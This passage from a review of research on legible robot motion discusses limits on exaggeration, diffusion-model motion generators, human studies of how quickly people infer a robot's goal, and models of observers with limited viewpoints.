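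Confidence and accuracy were higher at a limit of 40 than at either extreme. People who saw the trajectory with a limit of 320 also believed more strongly that the robot was heading for neither goal (p < 0.001), a reaction that the two-goal model cannot represent. The evidence for the fall in confidence is weaker. The effect across the three limits has a p-value of 0.03, but the paper gives p = 0.45 for the comparison of 40 with 320, which would mean no significant difference. The 0.45 looks like a misprint, since the accompanying statistic, t(57) = 2.43, normally corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02.

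The study supports a limit on exaggeration but does not show where to set it. The follow-up skipped 80 and 160, so confusion could begin anywhere between 40 and 320. These values also depend on the units of C and come from one scene with a moving dot, so an engineer cannot assume that 40 will work for a robot arm. Dragan and Srinivasa leave the choice of β open, but suggest learning it from each user or setting it according to how ambiguous the scene is. They also acknowledge that the trust region keeps the planner away from cases where the observer model fails but does not correct the model.

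### Other evidence on the right amount

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength of legibility in a system where a person steers a robot with a joystick while the robot infers which object they want and helps them reach it. The robot's motion has to reveal which object it has inferred, so that the person knows whether to let go of the joystick or correct the robot.

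Since nobody can plan a whole path around unpredictable joystick input, the robot chooses one action at a time. It compares how probable an action would be for someone pursuing the inferred goal and for someone pursuing the most easily confused alternative. It then chooses the action with the best total of task performance and legibility, where a weight λ determines how much legibility counts. (This λ is a fixed setting, unlike the multiplier in the trust region.)

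In a simulation, 20 participants steered a dot toward one of two closely spaced goals. Halfway through each trial, the researchers paused the motion and asked whether the robot had understood. The participants also rated the collaboration out of 10.

| Legibility weight λ | Said the robot had understood | Identified the inferred goal | Mean collaboration rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 54% | 4.25 |
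| 5 | 96% | 96% | 7.00 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 6.95 |

The medium setting produced almost all of the benefit. On average, participants found the motion more intuitive at the strongest setting, but some found it too assertive and preferred the medium one. The best amount of exaggeration for clarity can therefore differ from the best amount for comfort, even when nobody is confused about the goal.

Liu and colleagues also tested 15 people with a real robot arm and two boxes eight centimeters apart, comparing no legibility with a legibility weight of 1. Legible assistance reduced the participants' joystick input by 27% but lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. The researchers did not test higher weights on the arm, so the experiment does not establish an upper limit.

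Other evidence raises doubts about exaggeration itself. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles standing five centimeters apart. An experimenter either ignored them or watched while they tried to make their target as clear as possible through movement alone. When watched, few participants exaggerated noticeably, and those few did so only when one bottle partly blocked the other. Instead, participants reached more slowly, averaging 750 milliseconds rather than 650, and opened their hands to the widest point earlier in the movement. Many also changed their grip.

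The video analysis could detect deviations of around 15 centimeters but not a centimeter or two, so the participants may have exaggerated too slightly for it to detect. In the pilot phase, two people who already knew the research exaggerated strongly, in much the same way as Dragan's robots. They may have learned the signal from the literature. The leaders in Vesper and Richardson's tapping experiments lifted their hands higher without knowing the research, but their partners depended on them to find the target.

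In Kebüde and colleagues' second experiment, 30 people guessed which object a simulated robot was reaching for. Slower movement and changes of grip led to faster and more accurate guesses, whereas exaggeration made the motion less expressive. This contradicts the moving-dot results, possibly because observers of a reaching hand can use its grip and posture as well as its path, and may find a large swing distracting.

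A robot can learn how much to exaggerate from people's reactions instead of having the amount set in advance. In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions*, Busch, Grizou and colleagues (2017) had a robot reach for colored buttons while a person tried to press a button of the same color as soon as they recognized the target. The robot received a reward when the pair finished quickly and correctly. Over repeated trials, its motion became more legible, and motion tuned to one person was also more legible to others. This method doesn't need a formula for what observers infer, but it needs many interactions with people.

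### Learning from demonstrations with diffusion models

Recent generators replace gradient ascent on a hand-written objective with neural networks that learn from examples of motion. Most are *diffusion models*. During training, researchers add random noise to the examples, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To produce new motion, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by inputs such as the robot's position and goal. Diffusion Policy, a widely used example, generates short sequences of robot actions that imitate the demonstrators' motion, whether or not that motion was legible.

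Bronars, Cheng and Xu (2024), in *Legibility Diffuser*, make such a model favor the most legible demonstrations. They train it on demonstrations in which people remotely controlled a robot, taking both direct and roundabout paths to the same block. The training is ordinary and requires no legibility labels. The system also receives a second goal, the one the observer might confuse with the actual goal, but only when generating motion. At each step it estimates the noise for the actual goal, for the other goal and for no particular goal. It then strengthens the first estimate and subtracts parts of the other two. This produces motion that is typical of reaching for the actual goal but not for the other one.

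A guidance weight controls how strongly the system does this, much as β controls exaggeration in the 2013 planner. High weights made motion more legible but could push the robot into situations unlike any in the demonstrations, from which it often failed to recover. Bronars and colleagues solved this by reducing the weight during the movement, so that the exaggeration comes early and the robot can still complete the grasp.

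In simulation, the system scored 1.14 for legibility, compared with 0.77 for Diffusion Policy, on a scale where 1 is the most legible demonstration. On a real arm, the scores were 0.68 and 0.42. The robot reached its target in all of the simulated trials and 97% of the real ones. But the legibility score is a formula that adds up the robot's distance from the other block, giving early moments more weight. Unlike the original score, which is an average of probabilities and cannot exceed 1, this sum has no upper limit, so a very large detour away from the other block would score highly. The only limit on such detours is that the model mostly reproduces the demonstrations it has seen. Bronars and colleagues left a study with human observers for later.

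*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) presents Legibility Modulator, a system that makes legibility adjustable. Its inputs are a number from −1 (most ambiguous) to 1 (most legible), the start, the goal and a map showing how strongly each position suggests that goal. One diffusion model uses these inputs to generate a path, and a second turns the path into robot actions.

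A program generated the training paths as smooth curves whose bends varied in size and position. Shi and colleagues scored each curve using the map, ranked the curves for each goal and converted the ranks into dial settings. In simulated reaching tasks in two and three dimensions, the system always reached its target, and legibility according to the map rose smoothly with the dial setting. At the top setting, the system roughly matched Legibility Diffuser.

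Shi and colleagues label the middle setting, 0, as the most predictable. That label is doubtful, since the path ranked in the middle for legibility isn't necessarily the one people expect. The map is also simpler than Dragan's observer model. It assigns each position a probability based on distance from the goals and leaves out speed. No human participants judged the motion, so a setting of 0.8 specifies a rank among computer-generated curves but doesn't establish how soon a person would recognize the goal.

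With a dial, someone still has to choose the setting. Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues (2026) automated this choice in *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy*. They first trained an ordinary Diffusion Policy on 200 computer-generated demonstrations per task, then froze it so that later training could not alter it. Next they added a small network that summarizes where the goals are and two others that adjust the motion's style. One style network learned from the most legible 20% of demonstrations, and the other from the most efficient 20%.

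Before generating motion, the system draws an ellipse that covers much of the area between the robot and its goal. If another candidate goal lies inside the ellipse, the system treats the scene as ambiguous and uses the legible style. Otherwise it uses the efficient one. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues compared it with Diffusion Policy and with their own reconstruction of Legibility Diffuser. These are the results for a simulated arm reaching for one of two blocks, on scales where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values in the demonstrations:

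| System | Ambiguous scene: distance from other goal | Ambiguous scene: efficiency | Clear scene: distance from other goal | Clear scene: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| Legibility Diffuser | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Legibility Diffuser exaggerates in both scenes, including the one where the straight path is already clear. The newer system exaggerates less in the ambiguous scene and takes a more direct path than either alternative in the clear one. It ran on a real arm without further training. However, it needed about five seconds to generate a motion, which is a long time when a person is reaching across the same table.

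The ellipse is a geometric substitute for an observer, and the tests included at most two goals. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues did not test whether people find the chosen motion clearer or prefer it, and they list user studies as future work. The system is unlikely to produce motion more legible than its demonstrations. This guards against absurd detours, but the limit on exaggeration comes from the curves the researchers' program happened to generate, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa looked for a limit in observers' reactions.

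## Do people read legible motion sooner and work better with it?

A legibility score predicts how people will interpret a robot's motion, so researchers test it by showing people the motion and recording what they conclude and when. In most experiments with two candidate goals, people identified the goal sooner when the robot exaggerated its motion, but in some experiments a straight path was at least as clear. There is less evidence that exaggerated motion also helped people finish their work sooner.

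### How researchers measure legibility

In the traditional method, a person watches a video of the motion and stops it as soon as they know the goal. Researchers often combine the stopping time and the viewer's answer into one score, as Dragan and Srinivasa did in their trust region study. The method matches the definition of legibility, but the stopping time also depends on how cautious the viewer is. Two people with the same belief may stop at different moments because one wants to be surer. Stopping times also give no information about the motion after the stop, which is why the trust region study needed a follow-up.

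Researchers can instead show everyone the same portion of the motion, such as the first half, and count how many people name the right goal. This removes the effect of caution, but it tests only the moments at which the researchers stop the motion. It also doesn't separate people who know the goal from people who guess, and with two goals, blind guesses are right about half the time.

A confidence rating helps separate the two groups, but people use rating scales differently. Someone who rates their confidence at five out of seven may or may not be ready to act on it.

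Liu and colleagues interrupted their simulated trials to ask what the robot had understood, but not their trials with a real arm, because stopping it would have disrupted the interaction and raised safety risks. Researchers who work with real robots therefore often time a joint task instead. They measure how soon the person begins the right action, how long the task takes, and how much of the time the person and robot move together. In hallway studies, they can also look at how smoothly people walk. These measures are closer to what an employer or coworker would care about, but they also depend on how fast someone works, whether they double-check, and whether they are trying to be fast.

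### What viewers inferred from videos

The first direct test was the 2013 experiment by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, which Dragan and Srinivasa describe in detail. A moving dot, the robot HERB or a human reached for one of two objects close together. For each of these actors, the researchers made two videos, one of a reach that scored higher on predictability and one of a reach that scored higher on legibility. They slowed the videos down and kept HERB's timing, elbow position and finger movements the same in both. They cropped out the human's head so viewers could not follow the eyes.

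They recruited 432 people online and tested legibility and predictability in separate groups. In the legibility groups, each person watched one video and stopped it when they knew the goal. The legible reaches had a mean score of 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing at random moments would have given 2.5. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019) but small, with the type of motion explaining about 2% of the variation in scores.

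The gain was clear for the dot and for HERB, and weaker for the human. People who watched the human's exaggerated reach usually answered correctly but waited longer to answer. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have firm expectations about human movement and lose confidence when it is even slightly odd. If so, a human actor should exaggerate less than a robot.

The predictability groups saw the actor in its starting position and drew the path they expected it to take to the goal. They then watched both reaches and rated how well each matched that path on a scale from 1 to 7. The predictable reaches scored 0.8 points higher on average, and again the type of motion explained about 2% of the variation.

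That average includes a failure for HERB, where viewers found the exaggerated reach at least as expected as the direct one. Some of their drawings showed straight lines, and others looked more like the legible path. The difference was clear for the dot, whose expected path was a straight line. Dragan and Srinivasa also count the human as a success, although the p-value they print, 0.28, would not be significant and may be a misprint for 0.028.

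The researchers then asked five people without technical backgrounds to describe how they expected HERB to reach, and got five different answers:

- The hand would come in from the right, because it was so big that it might knock over the other object.
- The hand would come in from the right, because a robot would be more careful than a human.
- The arm was too stiff for a natural reach and would move one joint at a time, so the hand would follow two straight segments.
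- The hand would grasp the bottle from above, which would suit its shape better.
- The hand would push against the other object and use it as a prop.

Each answer is a sensible guess about how an unfamiliar machine would move efficiently, so the principle of rational action may hold even though the cost function was wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa assumed that everyone expected a short, smooth hand path, but these five people considered the size of the hand, the joints and the risk of a collision.

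The study supports the claim that exaggeration makes HERB's goal easier to infer. It does not show a conflict between legibility and predictability for HERB, because the more legible reach was no less expected. This result also leaves the cause of HERB's gain uncertain. Some viewers may have recognized the exaggerated reach early because it was roughly how they thought HERB would reach for that object.

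### Working beside the robot

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) asked 18 people to prepare tea orders with HERB rather than watch a robot on video. The robot fetched one of four colored cups while the participant gathered ingredients from bins of the same color. To start early, the participant had to infer which cup the robot was reaching for.

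Each round had four orders. Participants knew that HERB would take the two front cups before the two back ones, so they had to infer its goal only for the first and third orders. The front cups were far apart, while the back cups were closer together and farther from the robot. This made the third order ambiguous, so it was the main test.

Every participant did a practice round and then one round with each type of motion: functional, predictable and legible. The experimenters called the types "programs" so that participants wouldn't look for differences in the movement. The order of the programs varied between participants, and all reaches took the same time.

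The researchers measured *coordination time*, which runs from the robot's first movement until the participant names the right color or starts to reach for the right ingredients. In the ambiguous scene, it was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = 0.01), and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. When the cups were far apart, coordination time did not differ between the two types of motion. The observer model predicts this pattern.

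The time until the last ingredient reached the tray did not fall significantly (p = 0.27). Video recordings suggest this was partly because some participants inferred the cup earlier but then hesitated and looked back at the robot to make sure, which used up part of the time they had gained. On average, people took slightly longer to gather the ingredients.

Still, 15 of the 18 participants had a lower total time with legible motion, so the gain may be real but small. Judging by the reported statistics, the test appears to have treated the 54 trials as if they came from 54 different people, which can hide a small improvement that most individuals share. A faster participant could not have made the pair finish sooner anyway, because HERB took longer to do its part than the participants took to do theirs.

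Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible program. It also scored significantly higher than the predictable one on a combined measure of which program was fastest, easiest and preferred. Ratings of fluency, trust and the robot's contribution tended to favor legible motion, but the differences were not significant. Participants felt equally safe with both, although *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other work in which legible motion improved perceived safety.

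Functional motion did much worse than predictable or legible motion. Participants took significantly longer to infer the goal and to finish, and some thought the robot was searching for a cup or trying to trick them. But the test was unfair to ordinary functional motion. The functional planner builds each path from randomly sampled arm positions, so its paths vary. The researchers generated a small set of paths and chose the one with the lowest legibility score, to show what happens when functional motion is accidentally misleading. A typical functional path would probably cause less trouble. The choice does not affect the comparison between predictable and legible motion.

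In *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues (2018) had another 18 people work with a robot. The participant picked up a cup on the left or the right, and the robot took one from the other side. The robot then moved either predictably or legibly to one of two bins, and the participant had to empty their cup into the same bin. In half of the conditions, the robot also tried to infer which cup the participant was reaching for by tracking their blue glove. In the others, it had to wait until the cup was gone.

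Legible motion had only a marginal effect on how soon participants started toward the right bin (p < 0.09) and no significant effect on when they settled on it. It affected their opinions more. Participants rated the team as more fluent and the robot as more capable and helpful when its motion was legible. Of the 14 participants who thought one program was clearly better than the rest, 11 chose one with legible motion.

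The researchers noticed that many participants timed their pouring to coincide with the robot's instead of trying to be quick. A person who sees early which bin the robot has chosen can use that knowledge to synchronize with it rather than to finish sooner. Total task time is therefore a poor measure of legibility when people value moving together. The same may be true of the tea orders, where one participant called out "Wait for me!" while hurrying to catch up with the robot.

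### Why participants called the exaggerated motion expected

Participants in the tea-order study also rated how predictable and how legible the robot's motion was in each program. They tended to rate the exaggerated reach higher on both, although Dragan and colleagues had expected the direct reach to be rated more predictable. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.91, so people barely distinguished between the properties.

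Some participants described the exaggerated motion as natural, direct or efficient. A few called the direct motion inefficient, or misremembered it as heading for the wrong cup at first. The researchers call this *rationalization*, meaning that participants found one motion easier to work with and concluded that it was the one they would have expected.

To check this explanation, the researchers ran an online follow-up that removed the need to infer a goal. Sixteen people watched a motion from the practice round and thought about how the robot would move in the ambiguous scene. They then watched the predictable and the legible reach and chose the one that better matched their expectation. They chose the predictable reach about 70% of the time (p = 0.025). That p-value is what 22 out of 32 choices would give, so each person probably chose twice. Two choices by the same person are not independent,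 so the result is somewhat weaker than it looks.

The follow-up is consistent with rationalization, but it changed several things at once. Its participants watched videos instead of working beside HERB, and they formed an expectation before they saw either reach. The original participants gave their ratings after the task, when they already knew how each motion had turned out, so it was hard for them to report accurately what they would have expected. The 2013 study avoided this problem by having people draw the path in advance.

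Ratings of legibility were not very informative either. Participants responded to the exaggerated motion a third faster but did not rate it as significantly more legible overall. The largest difference was in how easy it was to predict what the robot was reaching for. The exaggerated motion averaged 6.61 out of 7 on that item, but the predictable motion already averaged 6, which left little room for a higher rating.

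If people who depend on a robot's signals rationalize exaggerated motion and come to see it as normal, the loss of predictability may bother them less than it bothers someone watching a video. But the participants worked with each program for only four orders, too few to show whether their expectations had changed.

### Straight paths and pointing hands

*An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths* (Zhao, Shome and colleagues, 2016) compared more kinds of motion and found less reason to exaggerate. Thirty participants faced a two-armed Baxter robot and a row of 15 colored cups, ten of which served as targets. They turned a physical pointer toward the cup they thought the robot was reaching for. A sensor recorded the pointer's position throughout the motion, so participants didn't have to choose a single moment to answer. Each person watched 150 eight-second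 reaches. The researchers measured when the pointer entered the target zone for the last time.

The robot used five kinds of path:

| Path | Movement of the hand | Direction of the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Straight, pointing | Straight line to the cup | Toward the cup throughout |
| Curved, pointing | Exaggerated curve | Toward the cup throughout |
| Straight, down | Straight line to the cup | Downward throughout |
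| Overhead | Above the cup, as in factory work | Downward throughout |
| Shortest | Whatever changes the joint angles least | Varies |

People identified the target soonest when the hand moved in a straight line and pointed at the cup. The curved path was second best, and the shortest path was worst. Zhao and colleagues note that this differs from the earlier finding that exaggeration helps.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. The curved path was slower to understand on average, but the paper lists no statistically significant difference between it and the straight pointing path in any part of the experiment. The "shortest" path was short in terms of joint angles, but the hand often overshot the cup and came back. It was not the direct hand movement that Dragan and Srinivasa call predictable, so its poor result is weak evidence about the value of exaggeration.

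The evidence for pointing is stronger. Two of the paths moved the hand along the same straight line and differed only in where the hand pointed. Participants settled on the right cup significantly sooner when the hand pointed at it, in all three blocks of 50 reaches. Pointing may therefore provide some of the benefit of exaggeration, often without lengthening the robot's path.

People also got better with practice. They improved most on the shortest path, which had confused them most at the start, though it remained the least legible of the five. But they had seen the same 50 reaches three times, and a robot that plans a new path for every task would give them less chance to learn.

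Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, compared several published methods in experiments with people and found that the best method depended on the arm's design and the measure of success. According to Kebüde and colleagues, simple, straight motions could be as expressive as exaggerated ones, depending on how humanlike the robot was.

The reaching experiment by Kebüde and colleagues offers a clue about when exaggeration backfires. Their score is the share of the video a person had watched when they gave the right answer, with 1 for a wrong answer, so lower is better. Each video either included or left out four cues: exaggeration, a change of grip, slower movement and an earlier opening of the hand. These are some of the results:

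| Cues in the robot's reach | Without exaggeration | With exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| No other cue | 0.533 | 0.629 |
| Slower movement | 0.504 | 0.602 |
| Change of grip | 0.515 | 0.493 |
| Change of grip, slower movement and earlier opening | 0.458 | 0.444 |

Exaggeration made the motion less clear when the robot kept its ordinary grip, but helped slightly in most combinations where the grip also changed. The reach with all four cues scored best. The grip may matter because a hand about to grasp a bottle from the far side has to travel outward anyway, so the swing looks efficient, whereas with an ordinary grip it has no obvious purpose.

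These scores may overstate the benefit of slower movement. The time a person needs to recognize a goal and press a key is a smaller share of a longer video, so slower motion could score better even if people needed just as many seconds to understand it.

### Do computed scores match people's guesses?

Researchers have proposed many formulas for legibility, and they usually test a formula on the motion it rates highest. Such a test can show that this motion is clear, but not whether the formula ranks other motions correctly. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) instead started with a set of hand-designed trajectories, measured how well people understood each one, and checked ten published formulas against those measurements.

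For the first data set, they filmed a real arm making eight different reaches toward one of three objects. About 80 people watched each reach, 640 in all. Each person saw the first 25%, then 50%, 75% and 100% of a single reach, and named the target each time. One of the reaches was deliberately confusing, and most people named the wrong target at first.

The formulas' scores mostly had correlations of around 0.5 with the share of correct guesses, where 1 would mean that a formula ranked all the clips as people did. The score from Busch and colleagues had the highest correlation, but it is computed from people's guesses. It takes as much work as asking people directly, so it is of little use for predicting their guesses.

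Even a correlation of 0.5 may overstate how well the formulas measure legibility. People usually understand a reach better as they see more of it, so a formula that only gave longer clips higher scores would also have a positive correlation. The formulas that rewarded short paths had negative correlations because the longer clips were clearer, and the penalty for length outweighed the part that measured legibility.

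The second data set tested whether the viewing angle matters. In a simulation, 102 people saw the first half of two reaches, each from one of three angles. Accuracy changed with the angle, but most of the formulas don't account for where the observer stands, so they gave a reach the same score from every side. Dragan's score, which had performed about as well as the others on the first data set, correlated negatively on this one because it rated the straighter reach as more legible and people did not.

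That result is limited evidence against the formulas because it rests on only two reaches. A formula that doesn't include the angle can only rank one reach above the other, so a single wrong ranking is enough to make its correlation negative. The researchers also used every formula with its default settings. Adjusting the scale of the cost function or the weight on early motion might have improved some of them.

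The paper recommends a method by Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2018), in *A flexible optimization-based method for synthesizing intent-expressive robot arm motion*. The method translates the arm's joint positions into a "goal space" and estimates where in that space the motion seems to lead. The version that uses velocity did best overall. In their own experiments with real and simulated robots, Bodden and colleagues also found that people collaborated better with motion from this method than from earlier ones.

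These correlations matter for the recent diffusion models because Shi and colleagues, like Bronars and colleagues before them, compared their systems using only computed scores. A higher score is some evidence that people will understand the motion sooner, but a correlation of 0.5 is weak enough that a system could improve its score without becoming any clearer to people.

### Why the results disagree

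The experiments that compared exaggerated with straight motion differed in more than their results:

| Study | How people saw the robot | Candidate goals | Source of the exaggerated path | Exaggerated compared with straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan and Srinivasa, video study | Slowed video | 2 | Designed to raise the legibility score | Somewhat clearer |
| Dragan and colleagues, tea orders | In person | 2 in the ambiguous scene | Legibility planner | Clearer |
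| Chang and colleagues | In person | 2 | Legibility planner | Marginally sooner response |
| Zhao and colleagues | In person | 10 | Curve inspired by earlier work | Slightly slower response, not significant |
| Kebüde and colleagues | Simulated video | 2 | Modeled on one person's reach | Less clear unless the grip changed |

Zhao and colleagues favor the number of goals as the explanation. In a row of ten cups, a curve away from one neighbor leads toward another, so a straight path scores best under the observer model, as it did for the middle bottle of three. The Baxter result is therefore consistent with the theory, but it counts against adding the same kind of curve to every reach regardless of what else is on the table. Evidence from crowded scenes remains limited. *Through the Clutter* (2024) notes that researchers had tested some earlier legible planners only with computed scores or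 in uncluttered simulations.

How the path was produced probably matters as well. The three studies that favored exaggeration used the legibility score to design or plan the motion for that particular scene. The other two used curves that weren't optimized for the targets in front of the robot. The trust region study suggests that an outward swing can lose its benefit if it is too large, too late or in the wrong direction.

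Viewpoint could explain part of the result from Kebüde and colleagues, whose participants sat opposite a simulated robot on a flat screen. The researchers mention poor depth perception as a possible cause. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, point out that earlier planners assumed an observer who knows the robot's exact position at every moment. A real observer sees the motion from one side, where a swing may look quite different from what the planner intended.

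People also use whatever other cues a robot provides. Dragan and Srinivasa kept HERB's fingers and elbow the same in both videos to isolate the effect of the path, but this also removed cues that a robot could provide in practice. When the hand already points at the target, or its grip fits only one object, people need the path less to infer the goal. An experiment that varied the path, the direction of the hand and the number of targets separately could show how much an exaggerated path still helps.

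Finally, the way participants report their guesses can change the size of an effect. In pilot trials, Zhao and colleagues had participants use a web page. The gap between the best and worst paths shrank when the team switched to the physical pointer, which took less mental effort to use. They suggest that legible motion might matter more to a coworker with other things to attend to than to a volunteer who only has to watch the robot.

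## What happens when the robot misjudges its observer?

A planner makes motion legible to the observer in its model. A real person may expect other movements, stand somewhere else, look away or have other goals in mind. That person may then learn nothing from the robot's exaggerated motion, or may infer the wrong goal. Researchers have mostly dealt with these mismatches separately. Most kept the idea of inferring goals from efficient motion and changed what the robot assumes about the observer.

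### When people expect a different kind of motion

People disagree about how an unfamiliar arm will move, as the five descriptions of HERB's reach showed, so the robot's cost function C may not match a given observer's. The designer can either change people's expectations or change C.

In *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa tried to change the observer's expectations. Robots often learn motion from human demonstrations, but novices find it hard to give good ones, so the researchers had the robot demonstrate to people instead. Twenty-five people watched videos of HERB reaching for a bottle in 13 positions on a table and were told to learn how it moved.

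Participants took a six-scene test before and after this training. For each scene, they looked at HERB's starting position, imagined the reach and described it. They then watched three reaches and chose the one they had expected, or none. The reaches differed by at least 20 centimeters at the hand or elbow, enough to matter to someone standing nearby.

Training raised accuracy from 62% to 77%, compared with 33% for random choice among the three reaches. People were 84% accurate in scenes that had appeared in the training, but they did not improve for two bottle positions that the training had left out.

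HERB's motion in this study came from a standard trajectory optimizer, and people found it fairly natural from the start. The researchers then changed C so that the arm moved its shoulder more and its wrist less, the opposite of how people reach. With this motion, training raised the accuracy of 24 new participants only from 34% to 48%. In scenes where the more natural reach was one of the options, 48% still chose it after training, while 43% chose the reach HERB would actually make.

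Accuracy was no better with 21 training examples than with 13, and it was lower with 29. Dragan and Srinivasa could not rule out chance, but they suspect that people who saw many examples formed a general rule that was less accurate than their memory of particular cases. The initial test may also have shown participants what to look for, so people who simply work near a robot might learn less.

The study measured predictability, but its result also matters for legibility because the observer model assumes that the person shares the robot's C. If about half of the trained observers still expect a different reach, the planner is exaggerating relative to a path that those observers did not expect.

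Familiarity also led people to stand closer to the robot. Sixteen people stood as close to HERB as they could while feeling confident that the arm would not hit them. After the training they stood about 19 centimeters closer, and eight of them stood too close to be safe. The rise in over-trust was only marginally significant (p = 0.059), but it suggests that people can gain confidence faster than accuracy.

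### Learning the observer model from people's guesses

*SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) proposes replacing the robot's hand-written model of its observer with a neural network. It trains the network on people's guesses about a robot's goal, which researchers already collect to evaluate planners.

Each training example consists of a path, the candidate goals and the share of viewers who chose each goal. For every point on the path, the network receives the robot's position relative to one goal and scores how strongly that position suggests the goal. The program adds up these scores along the path for each goal and converts the totals into probabilities. Training adjusts the network until the probabilities match the viewers' choices.

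The network scores one goal at a time, so it can handle a table with any number of objects. Systems that learn the motion itself, such as the one by Busch and colleagues, usually need retraining for each new scene.

For the published tests, however, Wallkötter and colleagues generated 100,000 random paths of a simulated arm above 250 tables and labeled them with four existing legibility formulas instead of human guesses. The network reproduced Dragan's formula with 94% accuracy on the training paths and 92% on tables whose number of cubes did not appear in training. For a version of the formula that accounts for the observer's viewpoint, accuracy was 91% and 89%.

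These results show that the network is flexible enough to imitate the hand-written formulas, but not that it can learn how people judge motion. Such formulas match people's guesses only loosely, so a network that copied them perfectly would repeat the formulas' mistakes.

Training on people would also take a lot of data. The network needed about 10,000 labeled paths to reach 80% accuracy, a tenth of what a competing method needed, but its developers consider 10,000 too many for people to label by hand. Where designers need safety guarantees, Wallkötter and colleagues suggest keeping an explicit formula and learning only some of its parameters.

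Another limit of the design is that the network takes only positions as input, so the order in which the robot visits them and its direction of movement do not affect the total. Participants in the maze experiments by Baker and colleagues gave the latest step a lot of weight, which a network of this kind could not learn to do.

### When the observer sees the motion from the side

Nikolaidis and colleagues replaced the all-seeing observer of earlier planners with a camera model. Their planner projects the robot's path and the goals onto a flat picture, as the observer would see them, and calculates the path's cost there. The rest of the legibility calculation stays the same.

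Suppose the observer in the earlier two-bottle example looks at the table from the left, only nine degrees above the horizontal, the same angle as the side view in one of the studies by Nikolaidis and colleagues. The right bottle is then behind the left one and appears slightly higher in the observer's view. If we ignore perspective, the bottles, which are 2 units apart, appear only 0.31 units apart. Moving the hand outward by one unit shifts it by only 0.16 units in this view, because most of the movement is along the line of sight, while lifting it by one unit shifts it by 0.99 units.

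If the cost is path length in the picture, the observer assigns the right bottle a posterior probability of 0.50 halfway along the straight reach and 0.51 at the turning point of the outward swing. The probability is 0.54 if the hand instead rises one unit above the midpoint of the straight reach. The lift raises the probability more than the swing does, although both make the path about 11% longer. If the goal were the nearer bottle, the hand would have to stay low, and the tabletop would limit how low it could go.

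All three probabilities are low because the bottles nearly overlap in the picture. No hand movement could raise the posterior above 0.58 in this example.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the idea with a moving point and then with a simulated arm, comparing paths of equal duration and cost. For the point, the path planned for the side view scored higher on legibility than the path planned for an all-seeing observer (196 responses, p = 0.040). Scores for both paths fell near the end, when the point moved down toward its goal. Several participants thought it was changing goals because moving down looked like coming closer in this view.

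The difference was larger with the arm. People named the right goal 20% of the time when the planner ignored their viewpoint and 44% of the time when it took their viewpoint into account. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that from some viewpoints the arm alone may not be enough to show the goal, and suggest using the robot's head and torso as well.

### When something hides the robot

The same researchers modeled what an observer infers while the robot is behind an obstacle. Until the robot disappears, the model uses the usual calculation. While the robot is hidden, the observer knows where and how long ago it disappeared. The model assigns a probability to each place the robot could have reached by then, with more weight on places along efficient routes. When the robot reappears, the observer again knows where it is, and the formula no longer includes the hidden part of the route.

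A planner with this model takes a fairly direct route behind the obstacle and uses the saved effort to exaggerate its motion more where the observer can see it.

In the test, a point passed behind a screen with a small window. The planner that accounted for the screen steered the point past the window, while the older planner swung wide and missed the window. The 94 responses favored the path past the window (p = 0.010). People's answers differed most while the point was partly hidden and hardly at all once it had come out, as the model predicts.

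### When the observer is looking elsewhere

Nikolaidis and colleagues assumed that the robot is visible unless something blocks the view, but a person in a large room sees only what is in front of them. In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (2022), Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni studied this problem with a simulated robot waiter. They dropped the rule that early movement counts most and instead weighted each moment by how close the robot is to the center of the diner's field of view, which they set at 120 degrees. Moments when the robot is outside that field count for nothing. Their formula also no longer assumes that the diner remembers the robot's path so far. It depends only on how efficient a route to each table through the robot's present position would be.

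Three hundred people watched videos from five seats at one table and moved a slider to show which of two tables they thought the robot was approaching. The researchers measured how long before the end of the path a viewer chose the correct table and stuck with it.

Personalized paths lengthened this period for diners with a poor view. For the worst seat, they raised the visible share of the path from 25% to about 44%. Diners who could already see the whole room gained nothing.

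However, when the robot was coming to their own table, diners in the two worst seats became unsure again more often on the personalized paths, an average of 0.59 times per path instead of 0.34 in one seat and 0.81 instead of 0.38 in the other. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to a sharp turn that made the robot look as if it would pass by, although it was always closer to the correct table. When they asked how people had identified the table, 158 mentioned the robot's direction of movement and only 63 mentioned its distance from the tables. People may rely more on a robot's heading as it crosses a room than the efficiency formula implies.

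*Legibot* (Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani, 2024) builds on this work with a planner that recalculates the robot's path as people move. The planner predicts the ordinary path to each person the robot might be approaching. It then compares the robot's direction of travel at each moment with the directions of these paths, and favors motion that resembles the path to the actual goal and differs from the others.

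Legibot also weights each part of the path by the robot's location instead of by time. Under the original time-based weighting, a person who looked up late would have missed the most heavily weighted part. Legibot's weight is largest where the robot is far from its actual goal relative to the other candidate goals. The score omits any part of the path outside the person's field of view, and a separate term favors paths that stay inside it.

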